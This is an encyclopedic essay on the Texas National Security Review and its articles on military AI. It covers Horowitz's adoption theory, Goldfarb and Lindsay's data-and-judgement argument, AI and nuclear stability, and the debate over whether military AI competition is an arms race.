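# The Texas National Security Review in the debate over AI and military power

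## The journal and the other outlets that publish on AI and war

The Texas National Security Review (TNSR) is a peer-reviewed quarterly journal of national and international security at the University of Texas at Austin. It is free to read online. Most of its articles are about diplomacy, grand strategy, nuclear weapons and the history of war. Since 2018 it has also published several well-known articles on artificial intelligence (AI) and military power.

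### Founding and aims

TNSR began as a joint project of War on the Rocks, a website that publishes commentary on defence and foreign policy, and the Texas National Security Network, an alliance of research centres and departments across the University of Texas System. Ryan Evans founded War on the Rocks in 2013 as an independently owned business. William McRaven, a retired admiral who was then the system's chancellor, set up the network in 2015. The Clements Center for National Security directed it jointly with another centre in Austin, the Strauss Center for International Security and Law. Evans (2017), in *National Security, Texas-Style*, announced the partnership in July and called War on the Rocks the network's "Washington-based action arm". The journal went online on 24 October.

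The journal's founders wanted its articles to be both assigned in university courses and read by decision-makers, according to the Clements Center's *Introducing the Texas National Security Review* (2017). Francis Gavin, a historian who has chaired the editorial board from the start, made the academic case for a new journal in *Texas National Security Review* (2017). He argued that history departments had nearly abandoned the study of war, and that political science, which had kept the subject, too often obscured it with method and jargon. Gavin was warier about writing for decision-makers. He argued that scholars should write so that officials can follow them, but that it is not their job to curry favour with governments, and that the best work often makes powerful people uncomfortable. Early contributors nonetheless included John Brennan, a former director of the CIA, and Senator John McCain,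 according to the Strauss Center's *Scholars Launch New Journal, Texas National Security Review* (2017).

### The end of the War on the Rocks partnership

William Inboden of the Clements Center was the first editor-in-chief. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, a political scientist who works on East Asian security and authoritarian politics, succeeded him in August 2024. According to the Asia Policy Program's *Announcing Sheena Chestnut Greitens as the Editor-in-Chief* (2024), TNSR was then still a joint partnership between War on the Rocks and the university, with Evans as its publisher, and Greitens was expected to work closely with the website's Washington staff.

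That autumn, Greitens (2024) wrote in *Evolving Challenges, Enduring Principles* that the editors were exploring new ways to distribute the journal. The University of Texas Press took over printing and distribution in January 2025, and the Spring 2025 issue was the first it produced (Greitens, 2025, *What Is Old Is New Again*).

War on the Rocks therefore seems to have lost its formal role at some point between August 2024 and January 2025. Those involved drew little attention to the change. Greitens's introduction to the Spring 2025 issue thanks the new publisher but doesn't mention War on the Rocks. Neither does *The Changing Face of War—And of Our Work*, a longer account of the changes by the directors of the two centres, Klein and Maguire, which opened the Winter 2026 issue. The Texas National Security Review's *Masthead* did not list Evans in July 2026. The Strauss Center's *Challenges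 and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) calls the journal a joint venture of the Strauss and Clements Centers and names no third partner. The remaining connection between the two outlets is their overlap of authors and readers.

The University of Texas System still funds the journal, as it has since the first issue, and the two centres still oversee the editors, according to the journal's description of itself. The new publisher changed how academics find the articles. Project MUSE, an online library of scholarly journals, now carries them, and Klein and Maguire expected them to enter the main citation indices soon. The articles are still free to read online, authors keep their copyright, and others may reuse the articles for non-commercial purposes.

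### Three formats

The Texas National Security Review (TNSR) publishes three kinds of article, which do not all go through the same checks. Its rules for contributors explain the differences.

Scholar articles, the journal's academic core, run from 8,000 to 16,000 words, excluding footnotes. If the editors decide that a manuscript suits the journal, they send it to at least two reviewers under double-blind review, in which neither author nor reviewer knows the other's name. The journal accepts work from any discipline and with any method, but authors who use statistics must present them in readable charts and keep formulae and regression tables out of the text. The editors reject arguments that a policymaker could not follow.

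Strategist essays, usually 3,000 to 8,000 words, come from people who have held senior military or civilian posts. The author must explain why that experience should give the argument special weight. Review is single-blind, so the reviewers know who the author is. The essays can also have less extensive footnotes.

Roundtables collect short essays on a new book or a common problem. The editors usually commission them, and the journal's rules don't describe any outside review for them. A good part of the journal's writing on AI has appeared as roundtable or Strategist essays, which may not have gone through the same review as a Scholar article, even though the journal is labeled "peer-reviewed."

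### Other outlets

The journal most similar to TNSR is *International Security*, a quarterly that Harvard University's Belfer Center edits and MIT Press publishes. Both print long, footnoted articles, mostly by academics, after anonymous review, but *International Security* has no equivalent of TNSR's Strategist section.

Think tanks, unlike journals, mostly publish work by their own employees. Three publish heavily on military AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a defence-policy institute in Washington. The RAND Corporation is a much larger research organisation that works mostly under contract, chiefly for the US government. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University. Staff teams can take on laborious data-gathering that a lone academic might avoid. For *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues,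 2020), for example, five CSET researchers examined the Defense Department's investments because they thought policymakers lacked this information.

The table shows typical practice. The TNSR figures come from the journal's own rules, but the other entries are approximate because a single think tank may publish both two-page comments and book-length reports.

| Outlet | Who writes | Who reviews | Length | Speed | Who pays |
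|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNSR | Academics; senior practitioners in the Strategist section | Editors, then anonymous outside reviewers | 8,000–16,000 words (Scholar); 3,000–8,000 (Strategist) | Decision in about three months, as a target | University of Texas System |
| *International Security* | Mostly academics | Editors, then anonymous outside reviewers | Similar to a Scholar article | Many months | Belfer Center; subscribers |
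| War on the Rocks | Officers, officials, scholars, analysts | Editors | Short essays | Days to weeks | A private business with paying members |
| CNAS | Staff and affiliated fellows | Colleagues and invited experts | Op-eds to long reports | Days for comment, months for reports | Foundations, companies, governments, individuals |
| RAND | Staff researchers | Internal and outside experts | Short papers to book-length reports | Days for comment, months or years for studies | Mostly US government clients |
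| CSET | Staff researchers | Internal and outside experts | Short data briefs to long reports | Weeks to months | Mostly foundations |

The gap in speed is clear in coverage of the 2026 war on Iran. By 13 April CNAS had posted Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), which reported that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets and had used AI to synthesise intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages. TNSR's Fall 2026 issue mentions the war only in the editor's introduction, *On War and Politics*, where Greitens (2026) asks what strategic gains it will bring. The journal takes three months to reach a first decision and then has to wait for revisions, so it cannot publish much faster, though it posts some articles online before the printed issue.

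The outlets differ more in their procedures than in their people. Paul Scharre of CNAS has written for TNSR. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp 2026), which returns to an argument the two had made two years earlier, ran first in War on the Rocks and then on the CNAS site. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has been a deputy assistant secretary of defense and sits on TNSR's editorial board. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) cites RAND and CNAS reports alongside TNSR articles. An idea can pass through all of these outlets, but only the two journals subject it to the strictest anonymous review.

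### Terms

Writers in all these outlets share a vocabulary, but they tend to define AI itself loosely. The Defense Department defines it as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. Horowitz points out in the 2026 essay that any such definition is difficult because people stop calling a task AI once a computer masters it.

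A **general-purpose technology**, such as electricity, has uses across the whole economy and is not a single device or weapon. Most specialists put AI in this class, according to Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues in *Policy Roundtable* (2020). This matters for military analysis because analysts cannot count AI the way they count warheads or tanks.

An **arms race** is abnormally fast, competitive growth in the military spending or forces of two or more rival states. People disagree about whether the term fits AI. At a 2019 conference at the University of Pennsylvania, nearly 88 percent of participants thought an arms race over military AI was somewhat or very likely within 15 years. Horowitz and colleagues, who reported the figure, thought the phrase might be inappropriate and preferred to speak of competition.

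A **security dilemma** arises when one state's efforts to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. For example, a country may automate its air defences only to protect itself, but its neighbour sees that it would be harder to retaliate against and arms in response. Security dilemmas can feed arms races, but a state can also join an arms race because it wants to conquer another state.

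**Strategic stability** is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. The idea dates from the Cold War, as Greitens recalls in *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability* (2026). Authors still define it differently. Harold Trinkunas and Herbert Lin, in their *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable, describe it as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear weapons. Horowitz's definition in the same issue is broader and covers any war that a state starts or escalates without deliberately choosing to.

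### TNSR's articles on AI, 2018 to 2026

The journal's main pieces on AI and autonomous weapons fit on a short list.

- **2018.** Michael Horowitz, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*: what advances in AI could do to the ranking of military powers.
- **March 2020.** Erik Lin-Greenberg, *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020): how AI could make it harder for allies to share burdens, fight together and reach decisions.
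- **2020.** The roundtable that Horowitz and colleagues introduced, with essays by Missy Cummings, Lin-Greenberg, Scharre and Rebecca Slayton on AI and international security.
- **2021.** Paul Scharre, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*: a case against describing military competition in AI as an arms race.
- **2023.** Jon Lindsay, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*: how military institutions limit what automation can do.
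- **Summer 2025.** Herbert Lin, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*: the costs and benefits of AI across nuclear weapons, their delivery systems and their command networks.
- **Winter 2026.** Nathan Wood, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*: whether autonomous weapons can obey the legal duty to tell lawful targets from protected people.
- **Spring 2026.** Horowitz, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*: why states that trust their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack should take fewer risks with AI.

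Lin-Greenberg's two 2020 contributions are easy to confuse in a bibliography. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* is a full Scholar article in volume 3, issue 2, and the other is a shorter roundtable essay.

As of late October 2026, the Texas National Security Review's online listing showed only podcast episodes after the Spring 2026 issue, several of them interviews with that issue's authors.

These pieces are a small part of what the journal prints. Six of the nine issues from Fall 2024 to Fall 2026 contain 33 articles and essays, not counting editors' forewords and book roundtables. Three of these, about 9 percent, concern AI or autonomous weapons. The issues of Fall 2024, Spring 2025 and Fall 2026 have none. Lin's essay is one of five articles in the Summer 2025 issue, which Greitens introduced in *When Conventional Wisdom Fails* (2025), and Wood's is one of six in Texas National Security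 Review's *The Changing Face of War* (2026). Even the special issue on emerging technology, Texas National Security Review's *Strategic Stability* (2026), has only one essay of seven with AI in its title; the others cover psychology, cyber operations, precision weapons and the theory of deterrence. The share is probably lower over the journal's whole history. If its 36 issues have averaged five or six pieces each, the eight entries above are roughly 4 percent of some 200.

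Horowitz wrote or co-wrote three of the eight entries, and Scharre and Lin-Greenberg each appear twice. Of the three most recent pieces, only Wood's came out in the section with double-blind review.

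## Two explanations of how AI changes military power

TNSR's articles on AI give two explanations of how it changes military power. Michael Horowitz argues that the effect depends mostly on which armed forces reorganise to use AI and how quickly others can copy them. Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that war lacks the conditions that make AI work well in business. He made this argument with the economist Avi Goldfarb in *International Security* and later extended it in TNSR.

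### Horowitz on adoption

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz treats AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile. AI can steer a vehicle without a pilot, pick out objects in drone video or help coordinate a whole operation. Horowitz reserves the term "military innovation" for a significant change in how an armed force organises itself and fights, so AI did not yet qualify in 2018.

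Horowitz estimates the effects using his adoption capacity theory, which holds that a military innovation's spread and effect depend on the money and organisational change needed to adopt it. He asks how a technology changes fighting, which organisations can absorb it and how fast it spreads.

A technology's effect on fighting depends partly on who has it. The machine gun helped the attacker when only one side had it, but once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the stalemate of the First World War. Horowitz thought AI might speed up operations and let large numbers of cheap, networked drones threaten expensive ships and aircraft. The number of weapons would then matter more, after decades in which armed forces had preferred a few high-quality ones.

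Horowitz's main example of absorption is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. The British were the best in the world at using battleships, and they valued the carrier mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield with striking power of its own. Other navies found this hard to copy even after everyone understood the idea. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and China's navy was only starting to become competent after two decades of work when Horowitz wrote.

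He expected similar trouble wherever AI threatens people with high status. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses algorithms to analyse drone video, was easy to accept because it took nothing away from fighter pilots. But the US Navy passed over the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it by itself, and spent its money on a refuelling drone that would support crewed aircraft.

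How fast a technology spreads depends on its cost and on whether civilians want it too. Railways spread quickly because companies wanted to ship goods. Stealth technology is expensive and complex and has only military uses, so few countries have copied it. In 2018, Horowitz couldn't tell whether military AI would be more like railways or stealth, so he described two possible futures.

In one explanation, useful military AI comes mainly from commercial products. Companies in many countries copy each other's advances, and their governments draw on the results. So first-mover advantage, the lasting edge a state gains by using a technology first, is small. Rivals end up with systems of similar quality and compete on how many they have and how skillfully they use them. Horowitz's extreme example of a difference in skill is the Battle of France in 1940, when both sides had tanks, radios and aircraft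 but only Germany had worked out how to combine them.

In the other future, the most important uses of AI are purely military, or training the algorithms takes more computing power than most countries can afford. Software that manages a battle has no close civilian equivalent, and even ordinary image recognition needs extra protection against hacking and deception in military use. States that are already rich have the advantage. Competition narrows to powers such as the United States, China and Russia, and any of them that fails to reorganise could lose ground. Horowitz thought the leading power was most exposed, because success makes it hard to argue for change.

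The article therefore makes conditional predictions and leaves open which condition will hold. This makes it hard to refute, since almost any distribution of military AI would fit one of its two futures. Its firmest claim is that access to AI alone will not determine how military powers rank, because the organisational demands will be heavy in both futures.

### Goldfarb and Lindsay on data and judgement

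*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022) starts from the standard economic principle that when one good becomes cheaper, the goods people use with it become more valuable. Cheap bread, for example, raises demand for butter. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper. "Prediction" means filling in missing information from available data, which includes recognising a vehicle in a photograph as well as forecasting the weather.

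A decision also requires data and judgement. Judgement, in this argument, means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet. As prediction gets easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable, and both are often scarce in war.

The two conditions produce four cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) gave an example of each in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier paper for the Brookings Institution.

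| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines do well: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People do better: strategy and command |

Automation is most dangerous where the goal is clear but the data are poor, because a weapon with precise instructions and unreliable information may fire on civilians or friendly troops. Intelligence work has plenty of data, but its mission can change, and someone has to notice when the data no longer fit it.

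By the same reasoning, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to let commanders concentrate decisions at the top when they can specify their judgement in advance. Otherwise, more people will have to make judgement calls, including junior soldiers who must decide whether to believe a machine's output. Enemies will then attack data and judgement directly, by corrupting AI training data, spreading disinformation or dividing allies. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars with more AI to be longer and less decisive.

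The next issue of *International Security* carried a related article on drones, *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022). It used recent fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh to argue that drones are vulnerable to air defences and need support from other forces. Both articles use a new technology to develop a general theory of war. Articles in TNSR focus more on the choices facing particular governments, as Horowitz does with the US Navy's drone budget. The journals differ only in emphasis, and Lindsay has written for both.

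### Lindsay on institutions

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that institutions give companies the data and clear goals that armies lack. Institutions here are the shared rules, technical standards and expectations that let people cooperate. A ride-hailing company can automate its routes and billing because maps follow common standards and it has records of many earlier trips. These institutions are weakest in war, because wars are rare and differ from one another, enemies lie, and people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for.

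Lindsay tests this against eight conditions that favour machine learning, which he takes from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. The conditions include large sets of examples, clear goals and a problem that doesn't change quickly. He finds that war makes only one condition easier to meet, tolerance for error, and that even this tolerance disappears in nuclear operations or a hostage rescue. The need for slow change is a problem for anyone who expects AI to speed up war, because faster change would make the AI less reliable.

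Lindsay's historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated defense against ballistic missiles. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from one of its advisory panels in the 1980s because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. Engineers could not test it under realistic conditions, and the enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of the attack. Programmers had repaired other military software in the field, including in Vietnam, but a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs. Parnas was writing about older kinds of AI, but Lindsay argues that the objection still applies because it is mainly about war rather than software.

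He accepts that armed forces already use automated weapons and will use more. But he claims that automation works where the task is already routine and bound by rules, so logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis suit it better than combat does. Even in those areas, armed forces will need more people to repair systems, negotiate access to data and settle disagreements between units, agencies and allies.

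Lindsay also doubts that winning battles with machines would win wars. Sending robots shows that a state can kill, but not that it is willing to suffer losses. Its opponent may test that willingness by attacking civilians or dragging out the war. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay 2024) adds that AI can change each side's power, costs, demands and uncertainty at once, so its overall effect on war is indeterminate. Lindsay notes that drones have become part of a war of attrition in Ukraine.

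Lindsay has less evidence for this part of the argument. He cites research on militants who attacked civilians more often after US drone strikes, but he describes his account of future AI wars as speculation. He also wrote, as a joke about past forecasts, that war "at machine speed" is always ten years away, but this is little help in judging the next forecast.

### Where they disagree

Both authors reject the idea that better technology automatically produces more power, and both expect the hard part to be organisational. They disagree about whether commercial success carries over to war.

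Horowitz thinks commercial AI can often be adapted for military use. He sees tagging holiday photographs and analysing drone video as much the same task. He accepts that other military uses may have no commercial equivalent, and expects the first state to master those to gain a large advantage. Lindsay doubts that anyone will master them fully, because the difficulty comes from war itself and affects every army. He therefore thinks everyone should lower their expectations.

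General-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT, which one company trains once and customers then use for many tasks, have since provided a partial test. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe how quickly these models reached the US government. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services made Claude available to US defence and intelligence agencies. Meta offered its Llama models the same month, and Scale AI adapted one for planning military operations. In December OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril, with air defence as one aim. This was about two years after ChatGPT was released, which fits Horowitz's account of commercial AI moving into military use.

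In the 2026 war on Iran, US forces used AI closer to combat than in the uses Lindsay thought most promising. It helped them rank targets and plan strikes, according to the Foreign Policy report on the war. Goldfarb and Lindsay would place this work among the tasks that people and machines should share. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, which is evidence of speed and scale, but does not show how many targets they identified correctly or what the strikes achieved politically. Lindsay's doubts are mainly about accuracy and political results.

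Chinese open-weight models are better evidence for Horowitz. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. By late 2026 the best of them were Chinese and only some months behind the strongest American models. Horowitz had pointed out that training an algorithm takes far more computing power than running it, and that finished software spreads easily. But he expected that if training stayed too expensive for most countries, AI would spread only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage. Open publication lets a country use a model without paying to train it.

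A lead of a few months is also short compared with the decades navies needed to learn carrier warfare, which strengthens Horowitz's case that adoption will matter more than invention. Lindsay could fairly reply that a downloaded model comes without secure networks, reliable information about the enemy or agreement on how to use its answers.

### What the focus on narrow AI leaves out

Horowitz confined his 2018 article to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. His 2026 article again sets aside artificial general intelligence and considers algorithms for particular uses. He defends this choice in the TNSR podcast episode *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*. He says a chatbot trained on the internet would not help anyone detect a Russian missile launch faster, because that takes specialised data.

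This is reasonable for missile warning, but it leaves out much of what general-purpose models now do. One model can write software, summarise intelligence, draft plans and carry out long tasks with little supervision. An armed force may adopt it in dozens of offices at once without judging each use separately, and any flaw in the model would then appear in all of them.

The forecasts in these articles have also aged badly. Horowitz's 2026 article cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to do mathematical research in about 45 years, but they were doing it by 2026. Similarly, one of Lindsay's conditions rules out tasks that need common sense and long chains of reasoning, which current models handle far better than the systems of 2023 did. His points about deceptive enemies and disputed goals have held up better, since more capable models do not remove either.

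Neither author says much about whether a country's lead in AI could help it extend that lead. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that general AI would reward the first country to build it only if others could not catch up, and he thought this unlikely. He did not consider that AI might speed up the development of its successors, the most obvious way for a small lead to become a lasting one.

### Nuclear weapons

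TNSR's Spring 2026 special issue was about how new technologies affect strategic stability. Trinkunas and Lin's *Introduction* gives three reasons for concern. Conventional and cyber weapons might disable nuclear forces, which would tempt states to strike first. The technologies are spreading to more countries, so deterrence no longer involves only two rivals. The technologies may also distort leaders' thinking in a crisis, by shortening the time to decide or by making leaders overconfident. The editors describe their contributors as collectively pessimistic about the short to medium term.

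Horowitz argues that the danger depends on how much a state trusts its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A state that is sure it can retaliate has no need to react at machine speed and little reason to accept an unreliable system. But if it fears losing its leaders or weapons in a sudden attack, it may authorize local commanders in advance to launch nuclear weapons, or automate more of the decision. Horowitz worries most about North Korea and also mentions Pakistan.

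Russia is a difficult case for this theory. It has a large nuclear arsenal, yet it has reportedly worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. That is plausible, but it means confidence in retaliation does not by itself predict restraint.

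AI could also weaken the confidence the argument depends on by helping states track missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz thinks this will be hard because launchers move before a strike can reach them, and monitoring submarines would take huge numbers of sensors and better batteries and communications. He accepts that the risk grows if these technologies advance faster than most experts expect.

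The other half of his theory is that trust in a new technology passes through three stages. People first trust it too much. Accidents and disappointments then make them trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their trust comes to match what the technology can do.

Overtrust leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it for errors. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. Horowitz fears that a future officer in Petrov's position would trust the machine. Undertrust is also a problem, because a good warning system can't give leaders more time to recognise a false alarm if nobody trusts it.

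The evidence for the three stages comes mostly from outside nuclear forces. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at monitoring a system than people with no aid. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) points out that behavioural research on automation bias in military settings is still limited.

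Horowitz writes that military AI is still too new to support even a weak empirical claim about its effect on nuclear stability, so his theory is better read as a set of expectations for later research to test. In the meantime, he recommends training for operators, agreements to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, and an arrangement for sharing information about autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. He acknowledges that the states that worry him most, those with the least secure forces, may be the least willing to sign.

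Herbert Lin's 2025 TNSR essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, divides the problem by the parts of a nuclear force, while Horowitz compares states and stages of experience. Lin's approach is more useful to an official deciding whether to approve a particular system, while Horowitz's is better for identifying which governments are likely to approve a dangerous one.

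## Whether military competition in AI is an arms race

A government that thinks it is in a race has a reason to field AI systems it would otherwise test for longer. Current US strategy treats military AI as a race that America must win. Scharre (2021) argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that states are competing over military AI but are not in an arms race. Other critics object to framing military AI as a competition at all, because they think doing so helps create the danger.

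### The race as official policy

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government body led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021. Its members wanted the United States to invest far more in AI and adopt it faster in the armed forces. They predicted that AI would cut decision times in war from minutes to seconds. But they gave a chapter to the risks, as Scharre points out, and concluded that the military's existing testing methods could not give enough assurance about AI. They expected Russia and China to field less thoroughly tested systems, and wanted Washington to warn both that unsafe systems could escalate a conflict by accident.

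The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, took a harder line in the AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He wants an "AI-first" force, which means redesigning military work as if today's AI had existed when it was first organised. He believes the United States is already ahead because of its computing power, capital markets and two decades of data from real operations. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument gives some reason to doubt the value of that data, which may be a poor guide to a war with China.

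Under Hegseth's orders, the armed forces should have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not in statute. Military exercises that make no real use of AI may lose funding. One of seven priority projects will develop AI agents for tasks from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Hegseth lists testing and certification among possible "blockers", and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people intend it to do.

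The Commission and Hegseth agree about the race but disagree about testing. The Commission thought the United States could compete while testing more rigorously, but Hegseth treats some testing as a source of delay.

The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that favours a firm line on China, argues that Beijing wants international arms control on AI partly because it intends to cheat and gain an advantage. If so, a treaty could leave the United States worse off. This is a reason to distrust treaties and move quickly, but it does not justify skipping tests, because a state can test its own weapons without anyone else's agreement, and testing makes them more likely to work.

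### Scharre's case against the label

Scharre agrees that AI will affect national power, and he expects the larger gains to come from civilian uses that raise productivity. But he argues that the military competition does not fit the scholarly meaning of "arms race".

Scharre uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states at once, caused by the competition between them. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. Scharre thinks the United States and China arguably meet the other conditions but not the one on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal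 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion.

That figure does show that AI was not driving an arms race in total spending. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in a year, its whole budget would have grown by only 0.7 percent. To raise budget growth from 5 to 10 percent through AI alone, it would have had to spend another $35 billion on AI, seven times what it was already spending on it.

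But a share of the budget in one year does not show how fast spending is growing. AI spending could double several years running and still be a small part of the total, as might happen early in a race confined to one technology. Scharre also gives no figure for China's military spending on AI, although Wallace's definition requires at least two states. Horowitz and colleagues mention estimates that the Chinese government was investing tens of billions of dollars in AI, but these do not separate military from civilian projects.

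More recent budgets give a different result. The Trump administration requested about $1.01 trillion for national defence in fiscal 2026, about 13 percent more than the year before, and in January 2026 the president called for $1.5 trillion in 2027. The first increase is near Wallace's threshold after inflation, and the second would be far above it. China's official defence budget has been growing by about 7 percent a year, so on published figures only the United States would meet the threshold.

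AI accounts for little of this growth. The 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 1.3 percent of the total. The 2020 figure was $5 billion, so the increase is roughly 18 percent a year, which would be abnormal by Wallace's standard. The comparison is rough because the 2026 figure covers drones as well as software, while the 2020 figure covered only research and development. Scharre's conclusion about the whole budget still holds, but military AI spending may be growing at the pace of an arms race.

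### Speed and testing

Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma. One of the two dangers he sees in it is that war could become too fast for people to control. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if an enemy's machines made decisions faster than American officers could, even if the decisions were bad. Each side might automate more just to keep up, which would leave both with no advantage and less control over how a war escalates or ends.

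Scharre's example is high-speed trading, which has contributed to "flash crashes" in which prices suddenly plunge. Stock market regulators can order an automatic pause in trading, but no authority can impose a pause on countries at war. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he warned of "flash wars" that spiral in the same way. He accepts the phrase "arms race in speed" in the biological sense, in which predators and prey keep adapting to each other, so his dispute with those who speak of an arms race is partly about what the term means.

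The other danger is that armed forces will skimp on testing to field AI before their rivals. Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

The Osprey case shows that deadlines can lead an armed force to skip tests, but the aircraft's programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Hegseth's strategy is more direct evidence for Scharre's fear, because it uses the race as a reason to remove obstacles, including testing. The strategy does not show that the Pentagon has fielded an unsafe system as a result.

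Scharre concedes that Hegseth has a point about slow procurement. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first operational deployment. Yet it went into production before its first test flight, so even a slow programme can start production too soon. Scharre recommends more money for testing, more openness about how it is done, and talks with rivals. He also advises governments to stop claiming that an AI arms race exists, because the claim could encourage other states to take shortcuts.

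### Expectations and feigned capability

In TNSR's 2020 roundtable, Horowitz and colleagues warned that countries that believe they are in an AI arms race may neglect safety, even if the belief is wrong. Eighty-eight percent of conference participants thought such a race was likely by about 2034, which was a forecast rather than a claim that one had begun.

Missy Cummings, an engineer then at Duke University, argued in the roundtable that a state can gain by pretending to have powerful AI, because its rivals may spend heavily to match or counter something that does not exist. A navy's ships were visible in foreign ports during the Cold War, but software is much harder to verify. In a demonstration, people may secretly be doing the work attributed to the AI, just as some technology companies have had staff pose as chatbots. Cummings therefore wanted governments to get better at detecting false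 claims before spending money to respond.

Some kinds of Chinese AI are easier to assess than they were in 2020, because analysts can run Chinese open-weight models and measure what they do. Military systems remain hard to judge from outside. In Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), one Taiwan-based analyst thought China may have overtaken the United States in AI for drone swarms, though the headline puts China behind overall.

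### Critics of the competitive frame

Some critics of the phrase "arms race" want little more than Scharre does. He quotes Heather Roff, who wrote in 2019 that the phrase "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) called for a practical mix of competition and cooperation between the United States and China.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, rejects more of the argument. In the 1980s she helped organise computer professionals against automating the command of nuclear weapons. In an interview with Hendrix (2021), *AI and National Security*, she criticised six premises she thought the Commission had left unexamined. The most basic is that Americans are safe only if their country is militarily dominant, and that this now requires dominance in AI. Suchman replied that the United States already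 spends as much on defence as the next ten countries combined, and that its militarism may create some of the hostility it is meant to guard against.

Suchman also questioned the Commission's independence. Its members included current and former executives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, whose companies could profit from the spending it recommended. In her view, people bring about arms races by talking about them as natural events, which makes a choice to invest seem like a necessity. She found the same circular reasoning in the argument that armed forces need more machines because machines will make war faster. Scharre describes nearly the same loop, but he wants states to manage it, while Suchman wants them to stop automating and negotiate limits.

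The companies have a documented interest in the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a notice to President Trump that read "America Must Win the AI War". It came from Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which sells to the military. A financial motive is a reason to check a claim carefully, but it does not make the claim false. Suchman's description of AI as essentially data analytics also fits the recommendation systems she discussed much better than it fits models that now prove theorems and carry out long tasks.

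Peter Quaranto, writing for Notre Dame's Kroc Institute in early 2026, argues that an unrestrained race would be very expensive and make accidents and escalation more likely. He cites a study of war games in which AI-supported decisions leaned towards aggressive escalation. For states that refuse a treaty, he proposes voluntary steps, such as better information security and measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors.

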